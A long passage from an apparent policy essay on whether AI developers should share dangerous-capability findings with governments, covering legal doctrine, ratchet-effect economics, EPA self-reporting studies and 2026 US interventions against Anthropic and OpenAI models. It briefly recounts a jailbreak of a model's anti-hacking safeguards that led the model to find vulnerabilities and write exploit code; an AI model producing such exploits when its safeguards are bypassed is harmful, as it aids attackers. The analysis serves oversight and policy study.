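Americans also have little legal recourse when the government fails to act on a warning. Madoff's victims sued the United States over the Securities and Exchange Commission's failure to stop his fraud. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York rejected their claim because the government is immune from damages suits over officials' discretionary decisions. American courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. An official who doesn't act on a warning therefore risks mostly political blame.

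English law gives more weight to official promises. If a public body makes a clear and unqualified promise, it can create a legitimate expectation, and a court may hold the body to that promise unless there is a good enough public reason to break it. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman a home for life at a particular facility, and the Court of Appeal ruled that closing the facility was unlawful. *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a tax case, may matter more to developers. The court said that a taxpayer who wants to rely on an official assurance must first put "all his cards face upwards on the table". By the same reasoning, a developer that described a finding selectively could probably not hold officials to a reassuring reply.

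EU law also protects legitimate expectations, but a company must show that an authorised source gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. It cannot rely on the current situation continuing when the EU institutions have discretion to change it. If the European Commission receives a safety report and says nothing, it has not assured the company that it will take no action on the model.

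A developer that wants the same treatment as a competitor has a weak case in Britain. In *Gallaher* (2018), the Office of Fair Trading fined several companies over tobacco prices and told one that had settled that the company would benefit if others won their appeals. When some did, the office repaid that company but refused to repay two others that had also settled. The UK Supreme Court upheld the refusal because equal treatment is not a separate ground for challenging an official decision, and because the office had good reason not to repeat a mistake at public expense. EU law recognises equal treatment as a general principle, so a developer there would have a better argument if it could show that the two models were comparable.

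The expectation that a developer will follow its own policy has more legal force, at least in California. Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its published framework. A report that a model had crossed a threshold would be useful evidence in such a case. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

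### Reports as proof of knowledge

A report can also be evidence in a lawsuit over something else. In a negligence case like that of the hospital hit by malware, it helps to show that the company foresaw the harm. The claimant would still have to prove that the company took too little care and that the model contributed to the attack. The second may be difficult to prove, because the attackers might have succeeded without the model.

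If the company reported a crossed threshold, the claimant can compare the safeguards its policy called for with those it used. Many American courts let juries treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although breaking them is not automatically negligent. Knowing about a danger can also increase the damages, since American juries may award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded it. Claimants generally cannot use safety improvements a company made after an injury to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover a warning the company wrote before the injury.

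In consumer-protection cases, the report matters if it contradicts what the company told others. Suppose a company tells officials that testers bypassed its safeguards in an afternoon, then advertises those safeguards to hospitals as reliable. US federal law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case before any attack occurred. The report would be strong evidence that the company knew its advertising was misleading.

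The same report can help a developer that acted on it. A developer that warned officials, repeated its tests at their suggestion and delayed the release has good evidence that it took care. A developer is in the most legal danger if it reports a serious finding and then releases the model unchanged. Reporting a finding to officials in writing therefore gives a developer a reason to add safeguards, even if the officials never ask for any.

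### The ratchet effect

Developers may also worry that officials will use what they learn to demand more of them later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), with centrally planned economies as a main example. A factory earns a bonus for exceeding its output target, but the planners then raise the next target.

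Suppose the planners add half of any excess to the next target, and the factory's manager values a bonus one period from now at 0.9 of the same bonus today. (This figure is called the discount factor.) An extra unit of output that earns a bonus of 1 today will cost the manager 0.5 in the next period, 0.25 in the one after, and so on. After discounting, these losses come to about 0.82, which leaves only 0.18 of the original bonus. In Weitzman's general formula, a bonus of b per unit is worth

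b ÷ (1 + λ/r),

where λ is the share of the excess that the planners add to the target and r is the interest rate, here about 0.11. The manager gains little by showing what the factory can do.

Weitzman's planners follow a fixed rule. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole let the planners deliberately revise their terms using what they have learned. The managers of an efficient factory may then pretend it is inefficient, because the planners will demand more once they know the truth. The planners would do better if they could commit in advance not to use the information, but the managers know the planners will gain by using it once they have it. The planners must therefore either pay more for honesty at the start or accept that the managers may hide the factory's efficiency.

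A developer that reports a dangerous capability is in a similar position to the efficient factory. So is one that tells officials about a cheap and effective safeguard, because they may then expect it for every later model. A government has even more trouble than a planner keeping a promise to ignore what it learns. The official who makes the promise may not control other agencies, a legislature can pass a new law, and an incoming president can revoke a predecessor's order, as Trump did with Biden's. Officials would also be irresponsible to keep the promise if a developer reported that its model could help someone make a pathogen, so developers would be unwise to rely on it. Agreeing on a response in advance can reduce the uncertainty, but officials who hear something alarming will still be tempted to ask for more.

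An example with invented numbers shows how much this fear could matter. Suppose that sharing a finding brings a developer a benefit of 2 now, in advice and goodwill, and that any restrictions that follow will cost it 10 in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the restrictions count as a cost of 9 today. If p is the chance that sharing will lead to restrictions, the developer gains by sharing only if

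2 > 0.9 × 10 × p, which gives p < 0.22.

A 22% chance of restrictions is thus enough to keep the developer silent, even though it would probably have escaped them. The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Developer shares if the chance of restrictions is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 22% |
| Sharing brings a benefit of 1 instead of 2 | 11% |
| Restrictions cost 4 instead of 10, because they also apply to competitors | 56% |
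| A developer that stays silent has a 20% chance of being caught, at a cost of 10 in the next period | 42% |

A developer deciding whether to share a finding should consider how much sharing would raise the chance of restrictions. If there was already a 25% chance that officials would test the model themselves and restrict it, and a report raises the chance of restrictions to 40%, sharing adds only 15 percentage points and the developer should still report. Independent testing by officials can therefore make developers more willing to report.

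The extra chance also varies with the finding. A developer might see a 5% risk in reporting a mediocre hacking score and a 60% risk in reporting that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. At 60%, the developer would need a benefit of 5.4 from sharing, nearly three times what the example allows. Events can also change these estimates. The White House added a framework on hacking abilities in August 2026, three months after the latest testing agreements, and a developer that saw this may fear further demands more than it did in May.

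### If nothing ever follows a report

Officials could try to remove this fear by never acting on what they hear. Developers would then have less reason to hide anything, but the government would gain little, because information is useful to it mainly when it changes a decision. This policy might even do some harm, since a company could release a dangerous model and later point out that the government had known about it and not objected.

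The government can respond without restricting the developer. For example, it can make the defensive preparations that Belfield had in mind, which cost the developer little or nothing. Such preparations work better for some risks than for others. A hospital can fix a flaw within weeks if someone tells it where to look, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen in that time. For the most serious findings, keeping the model unreleased or strengthening its safeguards may be the only response quick enough.

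Many recipients also have limited ability to respond. Kolt and colleagues wanted the government bodies that receive reports to have the resources and legal authority to design and carry out a policy response, and they warned that some might lack the capacity. The British and American institutes can analyse a finding, but to get it acted on they have to persuade the developer or find another part of government with the power to act. Each additional office that learns of the finding adds to the developer's worries about where it will end up.

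In the numerical example, a government that could commit to a policy in advance would do best to impose restrictions after slightly less than 22% of reports, because developers would keep reporting and it could still act on some of what it learned. But real findings vary in severity. The government would want to act on the worst ones, and developers could usually guess which those were and withhold them. It would probably do better to make its restrictions less harmful to the developer that reports, for example by also applying them to competitors with similar models, than to promise that they will be rare.

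### What happened to firms that reported environmental violations

Direct evidence on AI developers is lacking, but researchers have studied American companies that reported their own breaches of environmental law. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. One part of the fine takes back what the company gained from the violation, and the other reflects the violation's gravity. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), the EPA waives all of the gravity part if a company finds the violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and meets several other conditions. A company without systematic audits can still have the gravity part reduced by 75%. The policy excludes violations that caused, or may have caused, serious harm.

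Fear of the regulator seems to have encouraged companies to report. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the example above, because immunity makes reporting less risky and enforcement adds to the risk of staying silent.

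The same researchers then looked at how the EPA and state inspectors treated facilities that had reported. The EPA had not promised these facilities fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a report meant. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to see reports as a "red flag". A developer with a dangerous model might reasonably fear that reporting it would raise the same suspicion.

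In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) compared facilities that reported violations with facilities that did not. They matched each reporting facility to others in the same industry with the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had reported violations. They followed the facilities from two years before the report to five years after, and controlled for lasting differences between facilities.

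After reporting, facilities had 17% fewer inspections a year than the comparison group would suggest. The drop was largest, at 23%, for facilities with clean records. The researchers found no evidence of a change for facilities with recent violations. Inspectors thus seem to have interpreted reports based on what they already knew about each facility, and on average they did not punish facilities for coming forward.

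Regulators may have been right to ease enforcement. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals at reporting facilities fell by 20%, or about 0.35 a year, from an average of 1.7 across the sample before the reports. The improvement again came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. Among facilities with recent violations, the estimated fall of 7% could easily have been due to chance. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the improvements at reporting firms justified the lighter enforcement. But matching cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, a facility that hired a better environmental manager might both report more violations and have fewer spills, without either causing the other.

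These results count against the simplest version of the ratchet argument, in which a company that reports a problem can expect closer scrutiny. They are weaker evidence about companies that did not report. A company that expected harsh treatment would have been less likely to report, so the 688 facilities probably overrepresent those that had little to fear. Inspections are also only one form of pressure, and the study did not measure whether regulators later used what they had learned to write stricter rules.

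Companies mostly reported minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping, such as failing to file a form about chemical emissions. They suggested that some companies might report small violations to distract regulators from larger ones. If so, the EPA received many reports without learning about the most serious violations.

Rewarding honest companies with fewer inspections could also weaken the oversight that helps keep them honest. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes research by Short on whether companies keep their promises to police themselves, which found that watching them was more effective than warning them.

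### How far this carries over to AI

The largest difference from self-reporting an offence is that a dangerous-capability finding is usually not a violation. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) explains why rewarding people who report their own offences can work. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 1 million dollars, so its expected fine is 200,000 dollars. If it can report itself and pay a certain fine slightly below that, it should. The regulator no longer has to find the violation, and the company no longer risks the full fine. When a developer voluntarily reports what its model can do, officials usually have no fine to reduce, so they would have to offer something else, such as useful advice or a limit on how they use the information.

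AI developers also have less reason than factory owners to fear that a regulator will discover problems they haven't reported. The EPA could inspect a factory whether or not its owner had reported anything, while the British and American institutes generally test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU is an exception, since the European Commission can demand information and evaluate models itself. The findings about enforcement pressure probably apply more to the EU than to the voluntary channels.

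The problems being reported also differ. A company can often correct a paperwork violation within 60 days and show that it has done so, but an AI developer may be unable to remove a capability without damaging the rest of the model, so it has to rely on safeguards whose strength is hard to prove. The EPA's policy also excluded violations that might have caused serious harm, so the studies provide very little evidence about how officials respond to alarming reports, which are the ones that matter most for AI.

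The importance of a company's record seems more likely to carry over to AI. The inspectors had years of data on each facility and became less strict only with those that had clean records. Government AI institutes have existed only since 2023 and deal with few developers, so they have much less evidence to draw on when a developer first reports something alarming. A developer with a history of promptly reporting ordinary results would probably get a calmer response than one whose first report was alarming.

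The closest parallel to the companies the EPA regulates is a large developer in California that discovers it has broken its own safety framework. The developer has a violation to report and could be penalized for it, but SB 53 does not guarantee a lower penalty for coming forward.

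## How voluntary early access worked out in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. Both companies had testing agreements with CAISI and had told officials about their models before release. These two cases are the fullest available test of whether voluntary sharing stays voluntary. They concern AI developers directly, unlike the studies of environmental reporting, but much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and company sources, who have an interest in defending their own side.

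### What officials knew about Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. It could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that security researchers had studied for decades, and combine them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws.

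According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic coordinated this release with US national security agencies and consulted them again when it added about 40 software companies. Officials therefore knew broadly what the model could do and had some say in who used it. Neither side appears to have published which test results Anthropic shared, or when.

The list of users soon led to a dispute. Anthropic gave the government the names of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved them. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 others. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan write that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic withdrew a telecommunications company's access. *They screwed us* (2026), by the news site Axios, reports that the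 White House said it had first threatened export controls, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without a threat.

No published rule specified whether Anthropic needed permission to add organisations to the list. The company seems to have thought it could add them and inform officials afterwards. Some officials, having approved the first 111 organisations, seem to have expected to approve any additions.

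### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The government had no formal procedure for a model like Mythos. On 2 June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, telling agencies to create one (Federal Register, 2026). Anthropic had worked with officials on the approach since April, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

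Section 3, which deals with unreleased models, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access. The Treasury leads the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the military, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role.

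Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its model is to the threshold. Outside observers can't apply the threshold because it is classified. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside section 3.

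Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to requirements on confidentiality, security and use. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

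The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. A draft that the White House shelved in May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, a long time in an industry where a company may release several models a year. The order also doesn't specify who decides when the company and the government disagree about a partner.

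Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue on the basis of section 3(c) alone. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under other laws.

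### How the government withdrew Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

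Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m. both versions were offline.

The letter required government approval before Anthropic made either version available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. A US official told Axios that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned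 Lutnick that night and said the models would have to come down, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The legal basis was doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and that it might conflict with constitutional protection for published code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls govern goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but the weights of a model like Fable stay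 in the United States while customers elsewhere use it over the internet. Anthropic complied with the directive, and the government lifted the controls before any court had ruled on them.

The government gave national security as its reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. That weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

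The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

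Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but its comparison was specific, and the government has not published its own tests. Officials could still reasonably have worried about what else users might get from Fable. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. On that view, a minor jailbreak matters more in a very capable model than in a weaker one, because a better jailbreak might give access to the rest of the model's abilities.

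### Whether earlier sharing played a part

In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable, the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A source close to the company said it had notified the government several times of the planned release on 9 June and that officials had not objected. But Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval. Neither side has published a document that would settle which account is right.

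Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. It is unclear which provision they meant, since the order places no duty on developers and the voluntary framework was not due until August. Perhaps they thought that Anthropic, having helped to shape the order, should have acted in its spirit by pausing when they asked.

The published accounts do not link the withdrawal to any dangerous-capability finding that Anthropic shared before release. The finding that set off the government's response came from Amazon, concerned another company's model, and reached officials two days after that model went on sale. If voluntary sharing did lead to restrictions in this case, they fell on a different company from the one that shared the finding.

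The list of Mythos users is the closest link to something Anthropic itself had shared. The Washington Post reported that the growing list and the Korean company damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, information that Anthropic gave officials about its customers may have made them more willing to act on Amazon's warning. But this information was about who was using a model, not test results, and officials objected to what Anthropic had done with the list. They might have objected more strongly if they had learned of the additions from someone else.

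Anthropic's public candour may also have counted against it. It had repeatedly described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and when it launched Fable, it acknowledged that no safeguard was likely to resist every jailbreak. An administration official later complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The official thus treated the warning as evidence of recklessness, though in a political argument and not in court. Most of this information was public, so little can be inferred from it about what officials would do with a confidential report.

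### The terms of Anthropic's return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate and asked for more, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have considered the original safeguards strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

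The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex to his letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes a second letter, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on standards and releases for these and future models.

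Anthropic set out its own commitments the same day, some of which built on earlier practice:

- It will give designated officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and send them its reports on threats before publication.
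- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

Under these commitments, the government would learn considerably more before a release. But they are poor evidence that developers will share voluntarily, because Anthropic announced them the day the government lifted the controls, after the company had gone nearly three weeks without its best products. Lutnick's reported terms include no penalty for breaking a promise, but one was hardly needed after the controls of 12 June showed what the government could do to a developer.

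Anthropic also blamed the confusion on the lack of an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and hopes it will let developers and governments discuss these risks in consistent terms. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would make officials' reactions more predictable, although they may hesitate to adopt one drafted by the companies whose models it would apply to.

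### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is closer to pre-deployment sharing. When it announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it started with a preview for a small group of partners and gave officials their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer.

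The accounts describe a request and mention no export controls or other legal order. Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, gives the model's advanced capabilities as the reason for the request. Neither OpenAI nor the press reported a specific test result or jailbreak behind it. OpenAI held daily technical discussions with officials while the wider release was on hold. On 8 July, 12 days after the announcement, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

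OpenAI told officials what its model could do and then received a request to restrict it. This is the clearest US case of a restriction that followed voluntary sharing, but the briefing may not have caused it. Officials had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier and might have asked OpenAI for a staged release whatever it told them. If OpenAI had launched without a briefing, it might have faced the same kind of order as Anthropic when customers were already using the model, which would probably have harmed the company more than a 12-day wait.

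OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* notes that the company presented the limit on early access as a short-term step. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Under the executive order, companies and the government are supposed to choose early users together, but customer-by-customer approval gives the government a veto. A developer may find this harder to accept than a delay because it also lets officials affect which businesses get a useful tool first.

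The request to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made the government's treatment of the two companies somewhat more equal, since both now faced restrictions, though OpenAI's was milder. But according to Axios, OpenAI did not know what Anthropic and the White House were discussing, so it could not compare what officials were asking of each company.

### The unpublished framework

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the agencies met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. The order had called for a classified benchmarking process but had not told the agencies to keep the rest of the framework secret. A company could know how to submit a model, how long a review lasts and how to contest the result without learning anything about the classified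 tests.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the White House framework for testing AI models, while officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published, and several senators wrote to the administration for details. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

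Meanwhile, the administration has publicly focused on a different arrangement, a White House accord on companies' internal controls that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. Trump praised it as "tremendous self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from June's scrutiny of models before release. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The accord covers how companies monitor themselves and does not specify what will happen if a developer shows the government a dangerous model.

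### Whether this is licensing

Critics across the political spectrum argue that the United States now licenses advanced models in practice. When Trump signed the order, an author at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours markets, called it a disguised licensing regime. The same author wrote in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved this. Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that it was unclear after 12 June whether the government had singled out Anthropic, until the request to OpenAI showed that it had not.

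Adam Conner makes the longest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published before his article in Lawfare. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now decides what a licensing authority would: which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. He also argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no company can treat a request as optional.

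Statements by officials support him, because they describe preclearance, whatever the executive order calls it. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that government systems were ready for it.

The main reply is that section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, added that the president could not have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also says that section 3(c) rejects an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.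 It adds that the classified benchmark supplies much of what such a body would need.

The administration describes what happened in June as an emergency. A White House official said that innovation was the administration's first priority "but our hands were tied", and Sacks said that officials had issued the controls reluctantly. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed to how quickly the government had resolved its concerns. The September accord emphasizes self-policing, which fits this account better than Conner's.

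Both companies accept some government role, but neither defended the way the government had acted. Anthropic, which suffered most from the government's intervention, has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that the June directive did not meet that standard.

The critics are right about June. For two weeks or more, Anthropic literally needed a licence to supply its models to foreigners, and because it could not tell which users were foreign, it could not supply the models to anyone. OpenAI needed no licence, but two weeks after the Anthropic directive, only a bold company would have refused. Section 3(c) is a weak reply to this because the Commerce Department did not rely on section 3. The argument that courts would stop unlawful licensing is also weaker than it looks, because a company may prefer a quick settlement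 to months in court with its main product offline.

It is less certain whether a system has existed since July. Two interventions within a month could be the start of a lasting practice or a reaction to one alarming generation of models, and the document that might settle this is secret. The word "licensing" also implies more clarity than Anthropic and OpenAI had in June. A licensing law would normally specify what standard an applicant must meet, how long a decision will take and where to appeal, and the companies had none of these.

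### What developers can expect now

Anthropic's experience suggests that telling officials about a release and hearing no objection does not protect a developer, though before June a developer could reasonably have thought it gave some protection. Whether officials had explicitly approved Fable or merely not objected to it, the government reversed course within four days of the launch, and American law would probably not have held it to what its officials had said. A developer that briefs officials should therefore expect them to reconsider when new information arrives.

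A developer also gains little protection by staying silent about a finding. Officials learned of the jailbreak from another company, and large customers, investors and security researchers will test any important new model soon after its release. As testing by officials would, this outside testing reduces the extra risk of reporting, but mainly for abilities that outsiders can find in days, such as hacking. Few customers have the skill or legal permission to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, so a developer could still hope to keep such a finding to itself.

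The severity of the government's response may matter more than its likelihood. In June, officials chose their harshest option, taking a product away from all its users, within a day of Jassy's call. A developer deciding whether to report a serious finding will probably now expect worse consequences than it did in May. If it does report, it has a strong reason to do so before launch, when a restriction would mean a delay rather than a recall. The American government may therefore receive earlier reports about models it would learn of anyway, and fewer reports of dangers that nobody else is likely to discover. This prediction is based on developers' incentives, since no one has published figures on what they have reported since June.

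Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. It had been in conflict with the administration since February, after it sought to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had never applied to an American business, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated, but several people close to the June talks blamed personal clashes and poor communication for the escalation. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and received a request instead of an order. That difference may reflect the politics, the timing or the models themselves, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

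## How shared findings are kept confidential, and where protection ends

Suppose a developer emails the American testing institute a report on an unreleased model. According to the report, the model found a previously unknown flaw in software that runs electricity substations, wrote a program to exploit it, and gave testers useful help with growing a dangerous virus. An appendix contains the prompts that drew out both abilities. The company and the government now each hold a copy. Confidentiality law mostly protects the government's copy, and the strength of that protection depends on who is trying to get the report.

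### Requests from journalists

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that came from a person and is "privileged or confidential". Congress did not define "confidential". According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, courts for decades asked whether release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied the information, or to make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

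The federal appeals court in Washington made an exception for voluntarily shared information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). A nuclear industry body had been giving the commission reports on safety problems at power plants, on condition that it did not publish them, and a campaign group asked for copies. The court ruled that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The judges reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it. The case closely resembles a developer's briefing, since it also concerned safety findings that an industry shared by choice. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented because the ruling left judges unable to check independently whether the industry's secrecy was reasonable.

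The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in a 2019 case about food stamps. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a news organisation had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps in a year. The Court held that such information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, because the government had long promised the shops privacy. Guidance issued by the Justice Department later that year says agencies can usually treat private information as confidential without an assurance, unless they indicated that they would publish it. A developer would still be wise to get an assurance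 in writing.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would have kept a weaker harm test, under which release had to do more than "simply embarrass the information's owner". Part of that test may now apply anyway, because since 2016 FOIA has generally required agencies to release exempt information unless they can foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), where a journalist wanted records about a drug's approval, the federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the company's commercial or financial interests. The drug maker's records stayed secret, but requesters can cite the ruling to argue that embarrassment alone is not enough. An agency could easily defend withholding the prompts in the substation report, which would help competitors and attackers, but it would have more trouble defending the withholding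 of a sentence that merely made the company look careless.

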